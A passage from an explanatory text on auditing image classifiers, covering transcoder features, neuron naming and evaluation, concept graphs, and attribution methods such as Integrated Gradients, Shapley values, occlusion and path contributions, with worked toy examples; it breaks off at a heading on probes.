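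The transcoder's settings affect which features the auditor sees. Chen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries and more active features improved the reconstruction but made individual features harder to interpret, so they compromised on a dictionary size of 6,144 and a sparsity of 35. Another choice would have produced a different list of concepts for the same network. The explanation also omits anything the transcoder fails to reconstruct, and Chen and colleagues note that theirs captures attention only indirectly. A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features reflect something the network learned, so some researchers train autoencoders on networks with random weights as a control.

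### How features get their names

A trained dictionary contains numbered features without names. The usual first step is to look at the images on which a feature is most active. Chen and colleagues do this and also mark the patches of each image where the feature is active. Their names for features, such as "wheels" and "windows", depend on a person looking at the pictures.

Several programs can suggest names automatically, and they need different kinds of labels. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, trace the oldest approach to Network Dissection, which compares a neuron's activations with images in which annotators have labelled every pixel. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, present a method called INVERT that needs labels only for whole images. It scores a possible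 name by

AUC = P(activation on a random image with the concept > activation on a random image without it)

A score of 1 means the neuron separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is chance. INVERT can also combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For one neuron in the image classifier ResNet18, it found "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which scored 0.96 but applied to only 0.3% of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required a broader description, it found "public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car", which applied to 1.6% of the images and scored 0.82. Both descriptions are reasonable, so the choice between them depends partly on how broad a description the auditor wants.

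INVERT's concepts here came from ImageNet's class labels and the broader categories above them, so the labels used to train the classifier also served as concept labels for its neurons. Bykov and colleagues tested the method on last-layer neurons, whose correct names are known because each neuron stands for one class. On three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT named 73% to 87% of these neurons correctly, compared with about 19% to 20% for Network Dissection.

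Other methods avoid concept labels by using a second model. CLIP-Dissect gets its names from CLIP, and Describe-and-Dissect uses a language model to describe the images with the highest activations. Bykov and colleagues point out that this adds another model that nobody can fully explain. The second model may also lack the relevant concept. If CLIP has never learned to recognise a particular hospital's marker on an X-ray, it is unlikely to produce that name.

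Checking a neuron's name is harder than suggesting one. In most studies, people rate how well the name fits the images with the highest activations. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that this test is incomplete because it doesn't check whether the neuron responds to other images that fit the name. Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs and someone names it "animal". The name passes because every image with a high activation contains an animal, even though cats and horses leave the neuron inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues instead calculate the correlation, over all images, between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept.

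This takes a concept label for every image, which they estimate would cost about $600 for one neuron and one name. The raters they hired were also wrong about 13% of the time. For a concept that appears in one image out of a hundred, this would produce about 13 false sightings for each real one. By choosing the most informative images and combining the ratings statistically, they cut the cost of their whole study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

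Across two vision models, Linear Explanations produced the best neuron names, outperforming the newer methods that use language models. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", and can learn from either class labels or the predictions of SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. With SigLIP, an auditor can name a neuron without concept labels, but would still need some to check whether the name is right.

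### Are single neurons good enough?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. If that was a mistake, an auditor could study the neurons directly, without choosing settings for a second network or introducing its reconstruction errors. Several studies in 2026 suggest that neurons are at least better units of explanation than researchers had thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations of language models in terms of MLP neurons can be as sparse as those that use autoencoder features.

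*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles seemed to have one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

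The essay's evidence on image classifiers is more relevant here. Cammarata had earlier found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron. With an improved architecture of the same size, trained on the same data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixtures of unrelated ones. This suggests that the old architecture was part of the problem. However, an auditor usually can't change a classifier's architecture, and the original InceptionV1 still has a messy last layer when Cammarata retrains it.

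In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested similar claims on a newer language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each word through a few selected groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

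Predicting when a neuron fires requires text and activations. The loss measures how well the model predicts the next word, so computing it requires the model's outputs and the word that actually came next, which serves as a ground-truth label.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge neurons by what they contribute to the output as well as by what makes them fire. Their work was part of a fellowship at Anthropic, whose researchers had argued in 2023 against using neurons as the unit of analysis. In one of their examples, a neuron fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", which connects two subjects that seem unrelated when the neuron is judged by its inputs alone. An automated description of when the neuron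 fires doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

This is good evidence for neurons, but it also shows the risk of explanations that leave out the output. An auditor who looked only at what activates the "John" neuron would probably have called it uninterpretable.

Other researchers doubt that the results make large models easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons for each word, so there was much more to explain. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters,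 2026) accepts much of the work but points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. Tests on ordinary text may provide little evidence about such problems.

A practical advantage of neurons is that they need no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Labels still seem worth collecting when someone already knows what to look for.

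It is unclear how far anyone will take the attempt to explain whole networks. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on decomposing networks completely into interpretable parts, but has since moved towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### Reading a graph of concepts from the weights

Lists of features or neurons still leave open how one leads to another. Chen and colleagues answer this by drawing a graph in which each node is a transcoder feature, and each edge shows how strongly one feature promotes another in a later layer. Because a transcoder's weights are fixed after training, they can calculate an edge without running any images:

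w(s→t) = ⟨ Σ over l in L(s,t) of W_decˢ˒ˡ , W_encᵗ ⟩

The decoder vector W_decˢ˒ˡ is what feature s adds to the network at layer l, and L(s,t) is the set of layers between features s and t. The encoder vector W_encᵗ is the pattern that activates feature t. If s adds (1, 2) in total and t has the encoder vector (3, −1), the edge weight is 1 · 3 + 2 · (−1) = 1.

This formula uses weights alone, but it can give a large value to two features that are hardly ever active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the weight by how often both are active:

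ŵ(s→t) = E[1(a_s > 0) · 1(a_t > 0)] · w(s→t)

An edge with a weight of 2 between features that are both active 30% of the time gets a corrected weight of 0.6. An edge with a weight of 5 between features that are both active 1% of the time gets only 0.05. Chen and colleagues call the graph "input-invariant", meaning that it doesn't change from one image to the next. But the correction depends on which images they averaged over, which don't have to be labeled.

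The method's steps so far use no class scores either, and they are enough to compare models. Chen and colleagues added up the edges between each pair of layers in three vision transformers. CLIP had dense connections among its deep layers. DINO, which learned from images without labels, had its strongest connections in shallow and middle layers. A transformer trained on ImageNet's class labels relied mostly on connections between neighbouring layers.

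To explain a particular class, they need images of it. They find the last-layer features that are most active on those images and work backwards along the strongest edges. An auditor without ground-truth labels could instead use images that the classifier assigns to the class, but would then have to read the classifier's outputs.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the features identified by the graph affect the classifier's predictions. For each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, they set the ten features with the largest weights to their average values and measured the classifier's accuracy. They compared the result with removing random features and with choosing features by only one part of the corrected weight.

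| Model | Nothing removed | Corrected weights | Weights only | Co-activation only | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 22% | 48% | 50% | 66% |
| DINO | 76% | 62% | 67% | 72% | 73% |
| ImageNet transformer | 70% | 44% | 60% | 62% | 66% |

The corrected weights found the most important features in all three models. Removing them greatly reduced CLIP's accuracy, while DINO's fell by only 14 percentage points. Removing random features from CLIP raised its accuracy by 6 points, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful. The test needs both outputs and ground-truth labels, though an auditor without labels could count how many predictions change instead.

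In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues used transcoder features to correct a classifier. The Waterbirds dataset mostly shows waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so a classifier tends to rely on the background. They sorted the images by background, which requires group labels, then traced which features were active and influential for each background and removed those that appeared for only one. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%.

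They also propose a rule for finding shortcuts nobody has suspected. They first find the feature that most influences the class's score. Then, on images of that class, they count how often each earlier feature is active together with it. A feature with a high weight in the graph that is rarely active on these images is a likely shortcut, because the model relies on it although it usually isn't there. A feature that is often present but has a low weight is harmless. They call a feature "causal" if its weight and frequency are both high.

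The rule picked out graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, two shortcuts that earlier research had also found. This is encouraging, but it is only two examples, and a person still has to look at images to see that a feature means "graffiti". The rule also uses a class score to choose the main feature and class labels to choose the images, although Chen and colleagues describe the discovery as automatic and free of human annotation.

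The rule also depends on finding images without the shortcut. In the cat-and-dog pictures, 90% of cats had a red patch, so the patch would have a high weight and appear in most cat images, and the rule would classify it as causal. Chen and colleagues try to avoid this by combining images from three datasets, which helps only if the datasets don't share the same bias.

Using predicted classes instead of ground-truth labels would make the problem worse. Among the four long-coated animals in the three-unit network example, half of the real cats have a patch, but both animals that the network classifies as cats have one. An auditor who sorted the images by prediction would see a patch on every "cat" and conclude that patches are a normal feature of cats.

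## Attributing a classifier's output to inputs and internal parts

Researchers can describe a whole layer in terms of clusters, features and neurons without mentioning any class. But to explain why a network classified one photograph as a cat, an auditor needs to know what raised the cat score. Attribution methods are designed to show this.

Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, write an attribution for an image classifier as

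A(i, F, c, x)

An attribution measures the importance of pixel i in image x for the score that the model F gives to class c. A negative value means that removing the pixel would raise the score. We can replace the class score with any other single number calculated from the model's outputs. An attribution therefore depends on the model, the input and this chosen number, called the target. Many methods also need a baseline, an input that represents the absence of features, such as a black image.

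The ground-truth label is not on this list. It matters only if someone uses it to choose the target or, occasionally, to construct the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to unstated choices of this kind.

### Choosing the target

| Target | Question | True label needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the predicted class | Why did the model choose this class? | no |
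| Score of the true class | What did the model find for and against the right answer? | yes |
| Difference between two class scores | Why this class rather than that one? | only if the auditor wants to compare with the true class |
| Loss | Which features made the prediction better or worse? | yes |

Attributing the predicted class's score and attributing the true class's score give different results only when the classifier is wrong, since otherwise the two classes are the same. If it mistakes a dog for a cat, attributing the cat score shows what contributed to the error, while attributing the dog score shows what supported the correct class.

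Explaining the score of a single class can be misleading when two classes share evidence. Suppose a floppy ear adds 4 to the score for "beagle" and 5 to the score for "English foxhound". An explanation of the beagle score would count the ear as evidence for a beagle, although the ear makes the model less likely to choose beagle over foxhound. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) calls an explanation of one class's score "pointwise" and one that compares classes "contrastive".

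Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, use the difference as their target:

M(x) = f_a(x) − f_b(x)

In the example, the ear contributes 4 − 5 = −1. Visser and colleagues applied this to a standard image classifier, dividing its last hidden layer into ten automatically extracted concepts for each class. One of the beagle concepts favoured the foxhound. Another was important for the beagle score but mattered much less for the difference between the beagle and foxhound scores. The model confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and for that pair, more concepts raised the beagle score while adding little to the ridgeback score. The concepts' scores were averaged over images that the model had classified as beagles, so this step needs no ground-truth labels.

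Choosing a probability instead of a class score also introduces a comparison. Classifiers usually convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_c = exp(f_c) / Σₖ exp(f_k), and its gradient is

∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c · (∂f_c/∂xᵢ − Σₖ p_k · ∂f_k/∂xᵢ)

The term in brackets is the effect of the pixel on the class score minus a weighted average of its effects on all the scores. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) therefore describes an explanation of the probability, unlike one of the raw score, as a weighted contrast. Two auditors could both say they explained "cat" and disagree only because one explained the probability and the other explained the raw score. To avoid this problem, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares methods only when they explain the same number.

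The loss is the attribution target that most clearly requires true labels. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, give an example where attributing it is useful. Their model used data from a US health survey to predict deaths. They introduced an error into the later test data by recording weight in pounds instead of kilograms. Attributions of the model's output still had roughly the same shape as in the training data, so the error would have been easy to miss. Attributions of the loss revealed it among people who had died, because the inflated weights led to many wrong predictions for them. The error stayed hidden among survivors because the model treated a higher weight as protective, so the inflated weights made its correct predictions more confident.

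Labels also enter when the question is how much a feature matters across a whole dataset. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) gives the general formula for importance based on loss:

v(S) = E[L(f₀, Y)] − E[L(f_S(X_S), Y)]

Here f_S is the model's average prediction when only the features in S are known, f₀ is its average prediction when none are known, and Y is the true outcome. An auditor could replace Y with the predicted class, but v(S) would then measure how well the features reproduce the model's decisions, including the wrong ones.

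### Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values

The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, or how fast the score changes with feature i. It fails when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

f rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though it is the only feature and f would be 0 if x were 0.

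Their solution, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. Its average is 0.5, and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is exactly how much f has changed. This illustrates completeness, the same property that Crabbé and van der Schaar rely on for hidden layers:

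Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line are enough to approximate the integral.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require an attribution method to give identical scores for any two networks with the same outputs on every input. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement. It normally needs white-box access to calculate the gradients, but its scores depend only on how the output varies with the input. Two networks that produce the same outputs through completely different hidden layers would therefore get the same Integrated Gradients explanation, but different computation-based explanations.

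Occlusion, which Miglani and colleagues call feature ablation, needs only black-box access. It replaces one feature with its baseline value and records how far the score falls:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

Changing one feature at a time takes one query per feature and one for the original input. But the measured effects can add up to the wrong total when features interact.

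Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with interactions by considering every order in which the features could arrive. We start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one by one, and record how much the score changes when feature i arrives. Averaging over all orders gives

φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( f(x with S and i) − f(x with S) )

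where n is the number of features and the features outside the named set keep their baseline values.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley values on f = min(x₁, x₂), with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zeros. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The table adds occlusion to their comparison.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Total | What it needs |
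|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 | gradients along a line |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | outputs for many combinations of features |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 | one output per feature, plus the original |

Suppose a model outputs min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the smaller input and the baseline is 0 for both. Occlusion credits each feature with the whole output, because removing either one reduces the output to 0, so the change is counted twice. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output rises only when both features have been added. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of the last two answers to the other is somewhat subjective.

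The amount of computation also differs. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, a single order of the pixels takes 10,000 queries, and there are far too many orders to try them all. Software therefore samples some of the orders or groups pixels together. The best-known tool, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP averages predictions over inputs that share the known features, instead of using a single baseline. This average is hard to calculate exactly, so a common shortcut is to treat the features as independent.

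A classifier with a thousand classes has a thousand scores, and an auditor might prefer one explanation that covers them all. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, prove that any method satisfying all four standard Shapley axioms must explain each output separately. The auditor can still combine the scores into one number and explain that, but the number is another choice of target.

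### What the baseline changes

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives dark pixels little credit. Choi and colleagues explain that the formula multiplies each gradient by xᵢ − xᵢ′, the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which is close to zero for a nearly black pixel. The dark hull of a boat can therefore almost disappear from the explanation, even if the classifier relies on it heavily. Blurred baselines cause a similar problem for smooth images, as do noisy baselines for grainy ones.

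Chen, Lundberg and Lee found the same bias against dark pixels in a classifier of small colour photographs, and reduced it by using 1,000 random training images as baselines and averaging the results. In another experiment, they explained a network's estimate of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. His age and sex were very important when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more. Both explanations are faithful to the network, but a doctor would probably find the comparison with older men more useful.

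Choi and colleagues construct a separate baseline for each image. They adjust the network's weights slightly to increase its loss on the image. Then they search for a nearby image that makes the original network respond as the adjusted network does to the real image. On a standard classifier, the predicted probability rose more steadily from this baseline to the image than from a black baseline. Computing the loss requires a label, so the attribution can depend on labels through its baseline. An auditor without the true label could try using the predicted class.

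### Scores for the three-unit network

The cat with a patch and a long coat has s = c = t = 1 and a score of z = 2. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network reduces to

z = s + 3c + 0·t − 2

The gradients for shape, patch and coat are 1, 3 and 0 everywhere, so with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives them scores of 1, 3 and 0. Occlusion gives the same scores, because removing the shape lowers z from 2 to 1, removing the patch lowers it from 2 to −1, and removing the coat changes nothing. Shapley values are also the same, since no feature's effect depends on the others. The scores add up to 4, the difference between z for the cat (2) and z for the baseline (−2).

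The zero baseline happens to describe a particular animal, a short-coated dog without a patch. Other baselines give other answers for the same cat:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Shape | Patch | Coat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-coated dog without a patch | −2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Average, if half are cat-shaped and half have a patch | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Long-coated dog with a patch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

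In the bottom row, the patch gets no credit because both animals have one. An auditor who saw only this row might conclude that the network uses the animal's shape and not the patch, even though the patch determines every decision.

Shape correctly gets credit in every row because it raises z, but it never changes a decision in this network. If the target were the decision instead of z, with 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", occlusion and Shapley values from the zero baseline would give the patch a score of 1 and shape a score of 0. Integrated Gradients couldn't explain this target, because its gradient is undefined at the jump from 0 to 1 and zero everywhere else. Credit for shape can still be useful. If someone raised the cut-off from 0 to 1.5, shape would affect decisions, and the network would start to classify dogs with patches correctly.

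*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines relevance using the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. For the cat, the patch alone guarantees the prediction, so the patch is relevant, while shape and coat are not.

They also show that SHAP scores can be worse than merely generous to irrelevant features. One of their examples is a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1:

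| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and only a change in the first feature could alter it. The average output over all four inputs is 0.75. Learning that the first feature is 1 raises the average by 0.25, to 1. If we already know that the second feature is 1, the average is 1.25, and learning the first feature lowers it by 0.25. These two changes cancel, so the first feature gets a SHAP score of 0. The second gets 0.25, the whole difference between this output and the average.

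This happens because SHAP measures how information about the features changes the average output, while an auditor probably wants to know what could have changed the result. It helps to use a target that is 1 when the output equals 1 and 0 otherwise, which gives the first feature a score of 0.5 and the second a score of 0. Létoffé and colleagues propose a related remedy, replacing the average output with a value based on whether a set of features guarantees the prediction.

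### Attribution from stored predictions

Occlusion and the practical versions of SHAP also test the classifier on unrealistic inputs, because they combine features from different examples. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, argue that the results may provide little information about how the classifier behaves on real data. Their alternative, DFAX, uses only a set of real inputs and the classifier's stored predictions for them, so it could work without access to the weights or gradients and without further queries.

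For an input x and a feature s, the score is

I(x, s) = p_s(x | predicted class of x) − p_s(x | all other predicted classes)

where p_s estimates how common values close to x's value of s are among the stored inputs in each group. A feature scores highly if its value is common among inputs with the same prediction and rare among the rest.

Suppose all eight kinds of animal in the three-unit network are equally common, and we use simple proportions for p_s. Every animal classified as a cat has a patch and no other animal does, so the cat's patch scores 1 − 0 = 1. Half the animals in each group are cat-shaped, so shape scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The coat also scores 0. These scores match the network's decisions better than 1, 3 and 0 do.

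The result depends on shape and patches being unrelated in the data. If there were as many cats as dogs, and 90% of cats and 10% of dogs had a patch, 90% of the animals classified as cats would be cat-shaped, compared with 10% of the others. Shape would score 0.8, even though it never changes a decision. DFAX measures how features are associated with predictions, so it can't distinguish a shortcut from the features that usually accompany it. An occlusion test could distinguish them because it creates the unusual combinations that Li and Ting object to.

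In Li and Ting's experiments on ten datasets, DFAX was better than five other methods that treat the model as a black box at identifying features that affected the classifiers' predictions. For example, one classifier predicted the tissue type of breast tumour samples from the activity of 314 genes. When Li and Ting kept the half of the genes that DFAX ranked highest and replaced the others with random values, 95.6% of the predictions stayed the same. With the genes chosen by DLIME, the strongest of the older methods overall, 79.5% stayed the same. This is encouraging, though replacing genes at random also produces unrealistic samples. Li and Ting accept such samples for testing an explanation but not for constructing one.

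Li and Ting note that DFAX runs equally well on ground-truth labels, but the result then describes how the classes differ in the data and has nothing to do with any classifier. An auditor who used a spreadsheet's column of true labels instead of its column of predictions could easily mistake the result for an explanation of the classifier.

### When something missing drives the class

A long-coated dog without a patch has a score of −2, the same as the baseline of zeros. There is therefore no difference in score to divide up, and the dog's three attributions are all 0, even though the network classifies it as a dog because it has no patch. The average baseline would solve the problem here, giving the missing patch an attribution of −1.5. The problem is harder to solve in a photograph, because no particular pixel represents a missing patch.

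A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calls this an encoded absence. It usually occurs because the neuron has a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, while something else keeps the neuron active.

In one test, a small network learned to assign images to class 1 if they contained a green pixel and to class 2 otherwise. Integrated Gradients explained class 1 correctly by highlighting the green pixel. For images in class 2, it highlighted pixels of other colours, which supplied the positive part of the score but didn't distinguish the classes.

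To solve this, Hesse and colleagues keep the class 2 score as the target and explain it on images from class 1. The green pixel is present in those images and gets a negative attribution. In the three-unit network, we can treat −z as the dog score and explain it for a dog with a patch. The patch gets −3, which shows that a patch counts against "dog". An auditor can choose images from the other class by their predicted class, so this method doesn't need ground-truth labels.

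Large classifiers also use the absence of features. Hesse and colleagues studied a network trained on ImageNet. For each channel of the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted into a corner of each image a small patch that the channel responded to least. The average activation fell from 0.18 to 0.03, whereas a random patch lowered it only to 0.16. Many of these absences seemed to help distinguish similar classes, such as breeds of dog.

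Attributing only one class's score can miss evidence from the absence of a feature, and so leave a shortcut in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a colourful sticker beside it. They then retrained it with a penalty on attributions of the benign score to the sticker. Its average accuracy on images without stickers rose from 51% to 77%. But when they put stickers beside malignant lesions, it recognised only 17% of them, because it still treated the absence of a sticker as a sign of cancer. Penalising attributions of the malignant score as well raised this to 43%, and raised accuracy on images without stickers to 81%, the same as for a classifier trained without the shortcut. The extra attributions roughly doubled the computation needed for training, and the method requires the true diagnoses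 and the location of the stickers.

### Following the score through the network

The same calculation can score hidden units and the connections between them, as well as inputs. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) score every path that runs from an input through one unit in each layer to the chosen output.

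Their derivation starts with Integrated Gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel is a sum over all the paths between them, and each path's share is the product of the gradients along its connections. If we leave the sum split up, a path through units i₀, i₁, …, i_L has the contribution

C = ∫₀¹ (∂A_L/∂A_{L−1}) · … · (∂A₁/∂A₀) · (∂A₀/∂α) dα

where A_l is the activation of the path's unit at layer l, A₀ is the input feature, A_L is the output, and α moves the whole input from the baseline to its actual value. Adding up all the paths that start at one pixel gives that pixel's Integrated Gradients score. Adding up all the paths through one hidden unit gives the unit's score, and adding up every path gives the total change in the output.

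The three-unit network has only three paths. For the long-coated cat with a patch, they contribute 1 (shape), 3 (patch) and 0 (coat), so looking at paths adds nothing. Paths become useful when one unit affects the output by more than one route. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, a and b, and a unit c that multiplies them:

d = a + b − ab

Each input has a direct path to the output d and another through c.

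| Path | Contribution | When a = 1 and b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a → d | a | 1 |
| a → c → d | −ab/2 | −1 |
| b → c → d | −ab/2 | −1 |
| b → d | b | 2 |
| Total | a + b − ab | 1 |

When a = 1 and b = 2, the two paths from a contribute 1 and −1, so the net score of a is 0. Removing a would raise the output from 1 to 2, so its occlusion score is −1. An auditor who saw only the net score might wrongly conclude that a doesn't matter. The Shapley value of a is also 0, so it would not help. The separate path contributions show that a raised the output directly and lowered it by the same amount through c.

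Liu and colleagues' method gives each path through c a score of −ab/2, which is the average of two effects. Disabling one of these paths and leaving everything else alone has an effect of −ab. Disabling it when all the other paths are already disabled has an effect of 0. The average equals the path's Shapley value in this example, though the two can differ in other networks.

Cancellation also occurs in trained networks. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues chose a first-layer neuron that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". Many of the 16,384 paths from this neuron to the score had substantial effects, but the positive and negative ones almost cancelled out. Across all the neurons in the layer, the ratio of total effects to net effect was about three times as large for paths as for single connections. The result was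 nearly the same in networks trained from three random starting points. Some increase is inevitable, since splitting a sum into smaller parts can only reveal more cancellation.

The obvious difficulty is the number of paths. A network with 784 inputs and twelve layers of 128 units has about 10²⁸ of them. Liu and colleagues find the strongest ones without listing the rest:

1. For each partial path, calculate an upper limit on the contribution of any complete path that begins that way.
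2. Extend the partial path with the highest limit.
3. When a complete path's actual contribution is at least as high as every remaining limit, record it, because no unexplored path can be stronger.
4. Continue until there are enough paths.

This method found the 100,000 strongest paths in the twelve-layer network in 11 minutes on a laptop. It isn't guaranteed to be fast, and memory becomes a problem in wide networks. Storing the gradients between one pair of layers in GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes.

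The results can also be hard to interpret. In a digit classifier with three hidden layers, less than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half of the output, compared with about 10% of the neurons in a layer. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the computation is sparser when divided into paths. But this network has about 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% could be more than a million, whereas 10% of a layer is about 13 neurons. Paths seem more useful for investigating one puzzling neuron than for summarising a whole classifier.

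Complete Path Contribution uses the weights and activations, and it can distinguish two networks that compute identical outputs in different ways. It is still an output-based attribution, because it always measures contributions to one chosen output. A neuron therefore has no single importance that holds regardless of the output chosen. For example, one first-layer neuron contributed almost nothing to the "3" score on images of a 3, but for other combinations of images and scores, it made a large positive contribution to the "9" score and a large negative one to the "8" score.

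An auditor could choose a hidden unit's activation as the target instead of a class score. The paths would then show how the input produces that activation, and the auditor would not need to read the classifier's outputs. But the paths would not show whether the activation affects the predicted class.

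## The difference between computing a feature and using it

A network can compute a feature clearly without using it. The main drawback of an explanation that leaves out the outputs is that it doesn't show whether a feature is unused or determines the class.

In the three-unit network, coat length is such a feature. For the long-coated cat with a patch, the activations are h1 = 1, h2 = 3 and h3 = 5. The label-free importance of Crabbé and van der Schaar weights each unit by its own activation on this cat, so the target is

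1·h1(x′) + 3·h2(x′) + 5·h3(x′) = s′ + 9c′ + 25t′

With a baseline of zeros, shape scores 1, the patch 9 and the coat 25. The total is 35, the squared length of the list of activations (1² + 3² + 5²). The table compares these scores with the attribution of the cat score and with each feature's share of the variance in the hidden layer when all eight kinds of animal are equally common.

| Feature | Label-free importance | Attribution of the cat score | Share of variance |
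|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| Patch | 9 | 3 | 26% |
| Coat | 25 | 0 | 71% |

The label-free scores correctly describe the hidden layer, where coat length accounts for most of the activity. Only an auditor who took them as reasons for the decision would be misled.

Clustering has the same problem. K-means splits the eight animals into a long-coated cluster and a short-coated one, and the network classifies two animals in each cluster as cats and two as dogs. Knowing an animal's cluster therefore doesn't help predict the network's decision.

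The size of an activation is also partly arbitrary. Suppose we halve the weight inside the second unit, so that h2 = max(0, 1.5c), and double the unit's weight in the score from 1 to 2. Every animal gets the same score as before, but the patch's label-free importance falls from 9 to 2.25.

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a feature the network uses, because that feature may account for little of the network's activity. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists. In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues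 (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained only about 5%. Along the two directions of greatest variance, the activations formed two clusters that matched the easy feature alone, so an auditor who looked only at these clusters would have missed the hard feature.

### What a probe can find

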